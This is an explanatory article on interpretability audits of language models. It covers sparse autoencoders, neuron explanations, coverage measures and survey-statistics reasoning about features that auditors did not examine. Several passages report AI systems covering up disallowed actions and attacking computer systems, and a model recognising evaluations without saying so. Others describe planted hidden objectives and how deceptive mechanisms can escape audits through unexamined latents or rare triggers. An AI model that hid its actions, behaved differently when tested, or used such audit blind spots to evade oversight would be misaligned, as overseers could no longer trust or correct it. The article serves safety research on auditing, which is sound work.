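# What an interpretability audit of some features can say about the features it did not examine

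## What does an interpretability audit examine, and what does it leave unexamined?

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine the numbers an AI model computes on its way to an answer and try to work out what they represent. Ordinary testing, by contrast, checks the model's answers to prompts. The aim of an audit is often to learn whether the model contains a dangerous mechanism, such as one for deceiving its users. Because models are large and the work is slow, auditors examine only some of the internals, but they often draw conclusions about the whole model. Survey researchers and ecologists have long had to draw conclusions about what they did not observe, and they have methods for doing so. Little published work applies those methods to the internals of AI models.

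### Activations, neurons and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. These lists contain rich information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot understand them directly.

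Some of the numbers come from neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit in the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers, and it outputs one number per token. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all the layers read from and write to.

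For years, interpreting a model one neuron at a time seemed hopeless because many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers began to look for a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally. For example, a feature might be that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog.

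The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the result interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up features whose directions overlap with it.

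A small example shows how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. Put three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and a readout along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero removes both false readings. If two features are active at once, each reads 0.5 when it should read 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. Shi and colleagues recount that Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on sparse features in 2022 and found that the networks did store more features than they had dimensions.

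If features overlap in this way, an auditor has to pull them apart before reading them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly entry i is active on this input. The encoder computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training penalises two things: the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and the total activity of the entries, which pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero on any given token.

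Each entry in such a dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but the difference matters for an audit because a latent is only a candidate for a feature. It may match one, capture only part of one, or match nothing the model uses. The people who train the SAE also choose the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples from a layer with 512 neurons, and focused their detailed analysis on one dictionary with 4,096 latents. No latent represents the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce.

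Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its standard examples of superposition and that most neurons in modern models are legible without any SAE. This dispute mainly affects which units an audit has to choose from, since an audit of neurons, like an audit of latents, examines some units and leaves others unexamined.

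### How a latent gets an explanation

The latents in a dictionary come without labels, and a million are too many to label by hand, so language models write the labels. The usual procedure, which an OpenAI project introduced for neurons in 2023, has two stages. First, an explainer model receives passages on which the unit was strongly active, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short description such as "legal wording about the end of a contract". A second model then receives the description and new passages without the activations, and predicts where the unit will be active. The score measures how well the predicted activations match the actual ones. It is commonly a correlation, near 1 if the description lets the second model predict the activations accurately and near 0 if it doesn't help. Auditors count a latent as explained if its score is above a threshold they choose.

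A good score is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature that someone has described well in words. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations of this sort. To learn whether a latent matters for a behaviour, an auditor has to intervene, for example by switching the latent off and measuring whether the behaviour changes. A *hazardous unit* here is one that contributes causally to the behaviour the auditor is looking for, whether or not its label sounds sinister.

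The score also depends on the passages used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum contributor testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's neuron explanations were based on and wanted to see the explanations tested on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and the odd tokens that make models misbehave. The request is fair because a description can predict a latent perfectly on ordinary web text and still be wrong about rare inputs on which the latent behaves differently.

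### The hope of a complete list

The idea of using interpretability as a safety check is older than SAEs. In a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help explain known safety problems and identify new ones. Their 2022 work on superposition made this hope more specific, and Chris Olah, a co-author, returned to it in 2023. The idea was that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check each one for deception or manipulation. Finding none would support the claim that the model has no such mechanism at all, which no amount of prompting can do.

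This plan depends on examining every feature. Bricken and colleagues explained that decomposition had to come first because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model. They saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" without splitting it into parts that a person can understand separately. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared the goal to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

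The two best-known interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, reported a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the old agenda as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The update says the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

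Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People need to find out why, and that often depends on learning what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

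A complete list remains possible, but it is less likely to arrive soon because fewer people at the leading laboratories are working towards it. In the meantime, audits are selective by design. For example, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates whole activation vectors into sentences. They found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The finding is valuable, but it covers only the activations that the auditors chose to translate.

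### What Barez and colleagues warn against

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the danger of examining only part of a model in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability for AI safety. They call it the partial coverage issue and give two hypothetical cases.

In one example from their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a team that analyses 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The deception circuit may be in the other 70%. They add that the example makes the large assumption that somebody can measure such a percentage. They also observe that it is hard to estimate how much an explanation leaves out, because nobody yet understands the missing computation.

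In the other case, a safety team has just fine-tuned a model. It tests the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious properties, finds that none contributes causally to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions can also influence deception, and the team never tested those. This case is more instructive because the team ran the causal tests properly but made a mistake in choosing which features to test. Testing the top 2,000 would help less than one might expect, because the team would still rank features by their descriptions, and the features it could have missed are the ones whose descriptions give no hint of what they do.

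Barez and colleagues also list three false equivalences that auditors take for granted. An SAE can reproduce a model's activations without reproducing its computation. A circuit that suffices for a behaviour on the test examples may omit backup pathways and unusual cases. A latent with a coherent, plausible meaning may play no part in what the model does next. Only the warning about circuits is strictly about missing units. The warning about plausible meanings concerns units that someone examined but misjudged, and examining more units would not fix that measurement error.

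They advise auditors to state explicitly what they examined, which tools they used and what those tools' limits are, and to claim no more than that supports. An auditor should write that "no deception circuit was found" among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributed to an output), not that no deception circuit exists. They also recommend behavioural and adversarial testing alongside the audit. The advice on wording is sound and easy to follow, but a company or regulator deciding whether to release a model has to judge the whole model. Readers will therefore make their own unstated inference about the unexamined part unless the auditor makes one openly.

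### Three ways for a unit to go unexamined

Survey statistics has terms for this step. Suppose a polling firm telephones some of a town's adults to find out how many support a new road. It misses people for three different reasons, each with a different remedy: they have no telephone, the firm did not dial their number, or they did not pick up.

A survey's frame is the list from which its sample can be drawn. For an SAE audit, the frame is usually all the latents of one dictionary. Survey researchers call it undercoverage when the frame omits members of the population, as a telephone survey omits people without telephones. An SAE audit's frame omits whatever falls into the reconstruction error, features in layers without a trained SAE, and features that never appeared in the SAE's training text. Barez and colleagues make a related point about proxies: a mechanism absent from the SAE may still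 exist in the model. More work on the same dictionary cannot fix this undercoverage. An audit of neurons can draw on a finite and complete list of neurons, but it still leaves out the attention layers. Researchers disagree about whether a complete list of features is even possible.

Units that are in the frame but were not examined are like the phone numbers that nobody dialled. Statisticians call them "not sampled". This is the least serious of the three gaps if the sample was random, and an auditor can always examine more latents. But if the auditors chose latents for their apparent relevance, as with the top 1,000, the unsampled ones may differ from the sampled ones in the respect that matters.

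In a phone survey, the people who did not pick up are nonrespondents. Their counterparts in an audit are latents for which the explainer model produced a description that failed its test. These are easy to overlook because latents with poor scores tend to be left out of the results table, even though the audit tried to explain them. Their number depends heavily on the tools and thresholds. Cammarata, who started the 2023 OpenAI project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he puts the share not yet understood at roughly 2 to 4%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

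An *examined unit* is one that somebody has looked at and that has an explanation good enough to judge the unit by. Every other unit is unexamined, whichever of the three reasons applies.

### An invented audit

In a hypothetical audit, the auditors run the explanation procedure on 100,000 of a dictionary's 1,000,000 latents. The procedure explains 60,000 of them well enough and fails on the other 40,000. The auditors judge 12 of the 60,000 explained latents hazardous, a rate of 0.02%. For simplicity, assume that all 60,000 judgements are correct, so the only source of error is the latents the auditors did not judge.

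| Group | Survey term | Number | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried, explained well enough | Respondents | 60,000 | 12 |
| Tried, no usable explanation | Nonrespondents | 40,000 | Unknown |
| In the dictionary, never tried | Not sampled | 900,000 | Unknown |
| Not in the dictionary | Undercoverage | Unknown | Unknown |

Coverage, the share examined, is meaningful only when its denominator is stated. The auditors could truthfully report coverage of 60% of the latents they tried or 6% of the dictionary. They cannot say what share of the model they examined, because the bottom row of the table has no count.

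The auditors could also make three different sorts of claim. The first is a rate, the proportion of latents that are hazardous. It requires the least data, since a modest sample is enough if the rest resemble it. The second is a total, the number of hazardous latents, which requires the size of the population as well as the rate. The auditors know the size of the dictionary, but somebody chose that size, and as Shi and colleagues note, an SAE can split one feature of the network into several latents. A total of 200 hazardous latents might therefore mean 200 mechanisms or far fewer. The third is that there are none, which a single exception refutes, however low the rate. It is the claim in both cases that Barez and colleagues describe. In the invented audit it is already false of the dictionary, but the auditors might still want to say that there are no hazardous latents besides those they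 found, which a single exception would also refute.

A single identity connects what the auditors saw to what they want to know. Write r for the examined share of the frame. Then

overall rate = r × (rate among examined) + (1 − r) × (rate among unexamined).

This is bookkeeping and involves no assumption: every latent in the frame is either examined or unexamined, so the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their sizes. In the invented audit r is 0.06, and the identity becomes

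overall rate = 0.06 × 0.0002 + 0.94 × (rate among unexamined).

The auditors don't know the hazard rate among the 940,000 latents they did not examine, and they can't infer it from their observations without assuming how the examined and unexamined latents are related. If the unexamined latents are hazardous at the same 0.02% rate as the examined ones, the dictionary holds 200 hazardous latents. If their rate is 0.1%, it holds 952, of which the auditors found 12 and missed 940. The audit results would be the same in either case. The unexamined group also combines 900,000 latents that nobody tried to explain with 40,000 that the explainer failed to explain, and there is no reason to expect the same hazard rate in both.

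Rearranging the identity gives the size of the mistake that auditors make if they report the examined rate as the rate for the whole dictionary:

examined rate − overall rate = (1 − r) × (examined rate − unexamined rate).

The error in an audit's estimate of the overall rate is the share of latents it did not examine multiplied by the difference in rate between the examined and unexamined latents. An audit with 6% coverage can therefore be exactly right if the two groups have the same rate, and one with 90% coverage can be badly wrong if the hazardous latents are concentrated in the unexamined 10%. Auditors can measure the unexamined share of their frame by counting, but they cannot measure the difference that way.

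The auditors may have drawn their 100,000 latents at random from the dictionary, or they may have started with the ones that looked relevant or easy to explain. This is still open, and the implications of the 12 hazardous latents depend on the answer. Later sections specify the selection method whenever they return to this audit.

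## How large is the unexamined part?

The size of the unexamined part depends on what the auditor counts. Researchers report coverage as a share of a model's units, its activation variance, its performance or the prompts it answers, and these shares can differ widely for the same model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that leave only 0.04% of the variance in its activations unexplained. Excluding one dominant direction raises the unexplained share to 33%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' output raises the model's prediction error by 4.6%.

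The r in the identity that connects the examined rate to the overall rate must be a share of units, because that identity counts units. The other shares weight each part of the model by its size or usefulness, and a hazardous unit may be small and rarely useful.

### Share of units

The simplest measure is

share of units = examined units ÷ all units in the frame.

By this measure, the invented audit's coverage is 6%. Cammarata uses the same kind of measure to estimate the share of neuron poles not yet understood, where a pole is one sign (positive or negative) of a neuron's activation.

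An SAE's latents change from one training run to the next, even when the dictionary size is fixed. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Across ten models, two runs shared between 47% and 66% of their latents. So an auditor who examined every latent in one dictionary would still miss roughly a third to a half of the latents a second run would have produced.

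Neurons don't have this problem, but in many recent models it is unclear which neurons to count in the total. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The diagram *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows a router that picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer, plus one "shared" expert that runs on every token. The 8 chosen experts contain 4,096 of the 131,072 neurons in all 256. An auditor could therefore examine every neuron that ran on a given token and still cover only about 3% of the layer.

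### Share of activation variance

A share of units treats a latent that is active on every page the same as one that is active once in a million tokens. Measures of variance give more weight to whatever moves the activations most. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄ is the average activation. The share explained is 1 − FVU.

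This score can mislead because language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers write these values, which cause later layers to attend to those tokens. The values are so large that most of the activations' variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions "content variance".

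A short derivation shows how much PC1 can hide. Write w₁ for the share of variance that lies along PC1. Any vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. This holds for the activations and for the SAE's errors. Let V be the total variance, so that w₁V lies along PC1 and (1 − w₁)V lies outside it. The squared error along PC1 is then FVU(PC1) × w₁V, and the squared error outside it is FVU(content) × (1 − w₁)V. Adding the two and dividing by V gives

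FVU(total) = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(content).

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

FVU(content) ≈ FVU(total) × 1/(1 − w₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the correction factor is 1/0.00112, or about 890. Multiplying the reported 0.00037 by that factor gives 0.33. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model measured.

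| Model | Variance along PC1 | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Excluding PC1 can reverse a ranking. Among the nine models in this comparison, Qwen's SAEs are the best and Gemma-2-9B's are the worst by total variance, but Qwen's are the worst when PC1 is excluded.

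Not every published score needs such a large correction. Delisle and Tan found that, in other groups' dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total error for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The ratio for Qwen Scope was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 once they removed the most extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. A reader who sees "99% of variance explained" therefore needs to know how the developers normalised and filtered the activations.

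Massive activations also distort which latents look important. Many SAEs limit how many latents can be active at once but not how strongly they activate. Such an SAE can rebuild PC1 from one latent that points along it, or from dozens that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Deleting one of those dozens upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so that latent ranks as highly important, even though another training run would build PC1 from a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random, so an auditor who started with the top-ranked latents would mostly be studying artefacts of one training run.

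Delisle and Tan's fix was to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, two runs then shared 73 to 99.5% of their top 50 latents. The content error for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 33% to 22%, which is still large. The remaining error is probably not pure noise, since Engels and colleagues, whom Delisle and Tan cite, found that much of an SAE's error is linearly predictable from the activations.

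Even a perfectly corrected variance score gives little information about rare features. If a feature is active at strength f on a fraction p of tokens and is otherwise zero, it contributes p(1 − p)f² to the variance. In an invented example, a common feature active on one token in ten at strength 1 contributes 0.09, while a rare feature active on one token in a million at strength 10 contributes about 0.0001. An SAE could miss hundreds of these rare features and lose less variance than it would by missing one common feature.

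### Share of performance

Another approach is to keep the explained part, discard the rest and see how well the model still works. Researchers usually measure this by the model's loss, the average of −log(probability) over many tokens, where the probability is the one the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two formulas are common:

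rise in loss = (loss with replacement − original loss) ÷ original loss

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with replacement − original loss) ÷ (loss with deletion − original loss).

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives the second formula with a deletion that sets all the activations at that point to zero. This baseline is so severe that almost any replacement looks good beside it. In Delisle and Tan's tests, replacing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with the SAE's output raised the loss from 2.51 to 2.63 nats. Suppose that zeroing the activations raised it to 10 nats. The SAE would then recover 98.5% of the loss. If a milder deletion were used instead, raising the loss only to 5 nats, the same SAE would recover 95.4%, and the unexplained part would appear three times as large.

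The rise in loss doesn't depend on a baseline, but it can also sound smaller than it is. The 4.6% rise for Qwen means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 11%. This is still a modest drop for losing a third of the content variance. Either the missing third has little effect on next-token prediction or it has a large effect on a few tokens, and the average loss can't distinguish between the two.

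### Goodfire's test on neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, they ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

They also tested whether short descriptions capture what the neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, which another model then used in three ways:

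- **Detection.** A judge model predicted from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues put these predictions in place of the real activations and undid 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
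- **Synthesis.** A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these for an audit because it measures effects on the model. Detection against random text is fairly easy, since a description such as "text about Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. In the simulation result, the description does not account for 27% of the restorable effect. That result covers the strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it.

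The 92.2% is a share of activations, not of neurons, and the ranking starts over on every token. A neuron among the weakest on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so in principle every neuron could be needed somewhere. The result shows that few neurons matter at a time, which makes individual computations easier to trace but doesn't reduce the number of neurons an auditor needs to examine.

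### The reply: smaller shares, larger numbers

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. This group tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

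In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold (36 × 21.5/37.9 ≈ 20).

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
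| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that computation is concentrated in a small part of the network. But for an auditor with a fixed budget, the number of neurons matters more, because someone has to read and check each neuron's description.

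inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. The arithmetic works if the shared expert is the same size as each of the others, with 512 neurons: (320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) is 18.1%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is half as many again as the headline figure implied, but it is still a small share.

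Using a mixture-of-experts model probably helped Goodfire too. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but in two other such models inneratom-ai found that much of this comes from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the identity of the token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared experts with dense layers by testing how well small sets of neurons could pick out a concept. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Both findings are reasons not to assume that Goodfire's numbers hold for dense models.

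None of this tests Cammarata's separate claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study on that.

### Why a small average loss can hide a rare failure

Suppose that a fraction p of tokens comes from some rare kind of input. Then

average rise in loss = p × (rise on rare tokens) + (1 − p) × (rise on all other tokens).

In a hypothetical model with a loss of 2.5 nats, a 2.9% rise is 0.0725 nats. Suppose one token in 100,000 triggers a hidden mechanism, and discarding the weak activations destroys that mechanism, raising the loss by 10 nats on each of those tokens. The average loss would rise by 0.0001 nats, about one part in 700 of the observed rise and too little to notice. If the test text contains no triggers, which is likely for ordinary web text, destroying the mechanism would add nothing to the loss.

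The same formula limits how common such failures could be. If no token's loss improved, at most 0.7% of tokens (0.0725 ÷ 10), or about one in 140, could have worsened by 10 nats. Failures this severe could therefore be occasional but not widespread. If the loss improved on some tokens, more of the others could have worsened this much.

Goodfire's procedure can be defended against this objection because it ranks neurons afresh for each token. A neuron that is silent on ordinary text but fires strongly on a trigger will therefore be kept when the trigger appears. Permanently deleting rarely used neurons would be much more dangerous. Goodfire's procedure is most likely to miss mechanisms that spread their effect over many weak activations, each below the cut-off. Tigges and colleagues provide evidence that most influence runs through strong activations, but this too is evidence about what is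 typical.

Researchers can also keep a neuron without understanding it. One appendix to the paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An auditor who knew the neuron only by the word "Colorado" would describe most of its behaviour accurately but be wrong about the tornado passages.

Auditors could improve on a single average by reporting the worst-affected tokens and measuring the loss separately on inputs that concern them, such as jailbreak attempts or long tasks with access to tools. This would still cover only the dangers they had thought of. An explanation can also match the model's outputs without using the same mechanism. The forum post *how far can observation take us* describes several candidate subcircuits that were indistinguishable by their inputs and outputs, even on inputs well outside the training distribution.

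### Share of prompts

An auditor can also ask how often anybody succeeds in explaining a whole answer:

share of prompts = prompts with a satisfactory traced mechanism ÷ prompts tried.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. These graphs trace the steps from a prompt to an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues first trained a more readable stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million latents. For each prompt, they then mapped how the active latents influenced one another and the next token. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

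Such graphs gave the team "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a share they describe as hard to quantify precisely. The team chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, so the figure isn't an estimate for everything people ask Claude. They call their published examples a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

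A failed trace can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a rhyming word that the model had planned before writing the line in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the right latents. An auditor looking for a deceptive plan would face the same ambiguity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

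Part of each prompt also remains unexplained after a successful trace. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds "error nodes" to each graph to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but two scores measure their influence. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes. In one representative graph for a smaller, 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Replacement is lower because gaps compound across steps. If 80% of the input at each of two steps were explained, only 64% of the two-step paths would be explained throughout.

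People then read a pruned version of the graph. In another of their examples, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87. An auditor can leave less of the computation unexplained by reading about four times as many nodes.

The same tool looks much better when measured by reconstruction error. The largest stand-in for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But when the 18-layer model's stand-in ran on its own, without error nodes, its top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

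One major cause of failed traces was attention. The graphs recorded that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the word it came from, which for many prompts was the most important step. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends in "Aunt", the original graph showed that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which explains very little. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this step, and found attention heads that search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The 2025 estimate of a quarter predates this substantial improvement, and the paper's case studies cannot provide a new success rate.

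Labour also limits this measure. Birardi (2025) says in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that an experienced person needs about two hours for a single prompt. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take one person roughly a working year. Birardi's automated pipeline groups related latents to shorten the work, but the published test covers only five prompts.

### Reporting the remainder beside the explained part

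Most coverage figures reduce the unexplained part to a single number. In July 2026, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed a method that also looks for features inside it. They train one sparse dictionary jointly on a panel of several models and describe its latents once. This dictionary is the atlas. To audit a new model, they run the panel and the new model on the same text, and fit a linear map D from the atlas's latent activations z to the new model's activations h. The audit then has two channels:

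atlas channel = D z

residual channel = h − D z.

The atlas channel expresses the new model in terms of latents that already have descriptions. The residual is what the panel's latents could not reproduce, and Wu and Che train a second SAE on it to search for features.

Wu and Che tested this on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving one out at a time. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen2.5 when each was left out of the panel. With Qwen in the panel the figure was still 53%, so much of its variance was unexplained either way. These percentages are far above the 0.04% for Qwen-2.5-7B, partly because a dictionary built for other models fits less well and partly because Wu and Che report the error per dimension, which uses yet another denominator.

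They then fine-tuned each of the two models to plant three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six paired runs, the top-ranked latent in the residual channel corresponded to the planted objective. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary shared between two models. Suppressing the leading residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none.

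This is good evidence that the remainder can contain what an auditor is looking for, and that searching it separately helps. The test was easier than a real audit, however, because Wu and Che ranked the latents by comparing transcripts that showed the planted behaviour with transcripts that did not. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden objective has no such transcripts. The second SAE also leaves a remainder.

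The paper acknowledges that its method also can't single out anything that all the panel models share, because the residual channel shows only how a model differs from the panel. If every model in the panel had learned to behave better when it detected a test, the atlas would include that mechanism, and a new model that did the same would not stand out.

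## Why are some features examined and understood while others are not?

The hypothetical audit found 12 hazardous latents among the 60,000 it could explain. Whether that rate holds for the rest of the dictionary depends on the selection mechanism, the process that determines which units are examined. Hazardous features may be more or less likely than harmless ones to have no latent, to have a latent that no one tried to explain, or to have one that the explainer failed to explain.

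### Three types of missing data

The standard classification of selection mechanisms goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. For an audit, it needs three quantities for each unit:

- Y is 1 if the unit is hazardous and 0 if it is harmless.
- X is everything the auditors recorded about the unit whether or not they examined it, such as its layer and how often it is active.
- R is 1 if the auditors examined the unit and 0 if they did not.

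The types differ in what the chance of being examined depends on:

missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

missing at random (MAR): P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

missing not at random (MNAR): P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y for some values of X.

Under MCAR, every unit has the same chance of being missing. An auditor would meet this condition by picking latents with a random number generator and then explaining every one of them.

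Under MAR (missing at random), a unit's chance of being examined can depend on its recorded properties, but hazardous and harmless units with the same recorded properties have the same chance. For example, an auditor might examine 80% of the frequently active latents and 20% of the rarely active ones, choosing at random within each group. The name "missing at random" is misleading because hazardous latents can still be much less likely to be examined than harmless ones. If nine in ten hazardous latents are rarely active, this auditor examines only 26% of the hazardous latents (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). The auditor can correct for this because they recorded how often each latent is active.

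Under MNAR (missing not at random), some unrecorded factor links how hazardous a feature is to whether it is examined and understood. An explainer model might succeed on 60% of harmless latents but only 20% of hazardous ones that are equally active and in the same layer, perhaps because the hazardous ones respond to subtler patterns. The auditor could not detect this difference from the records.

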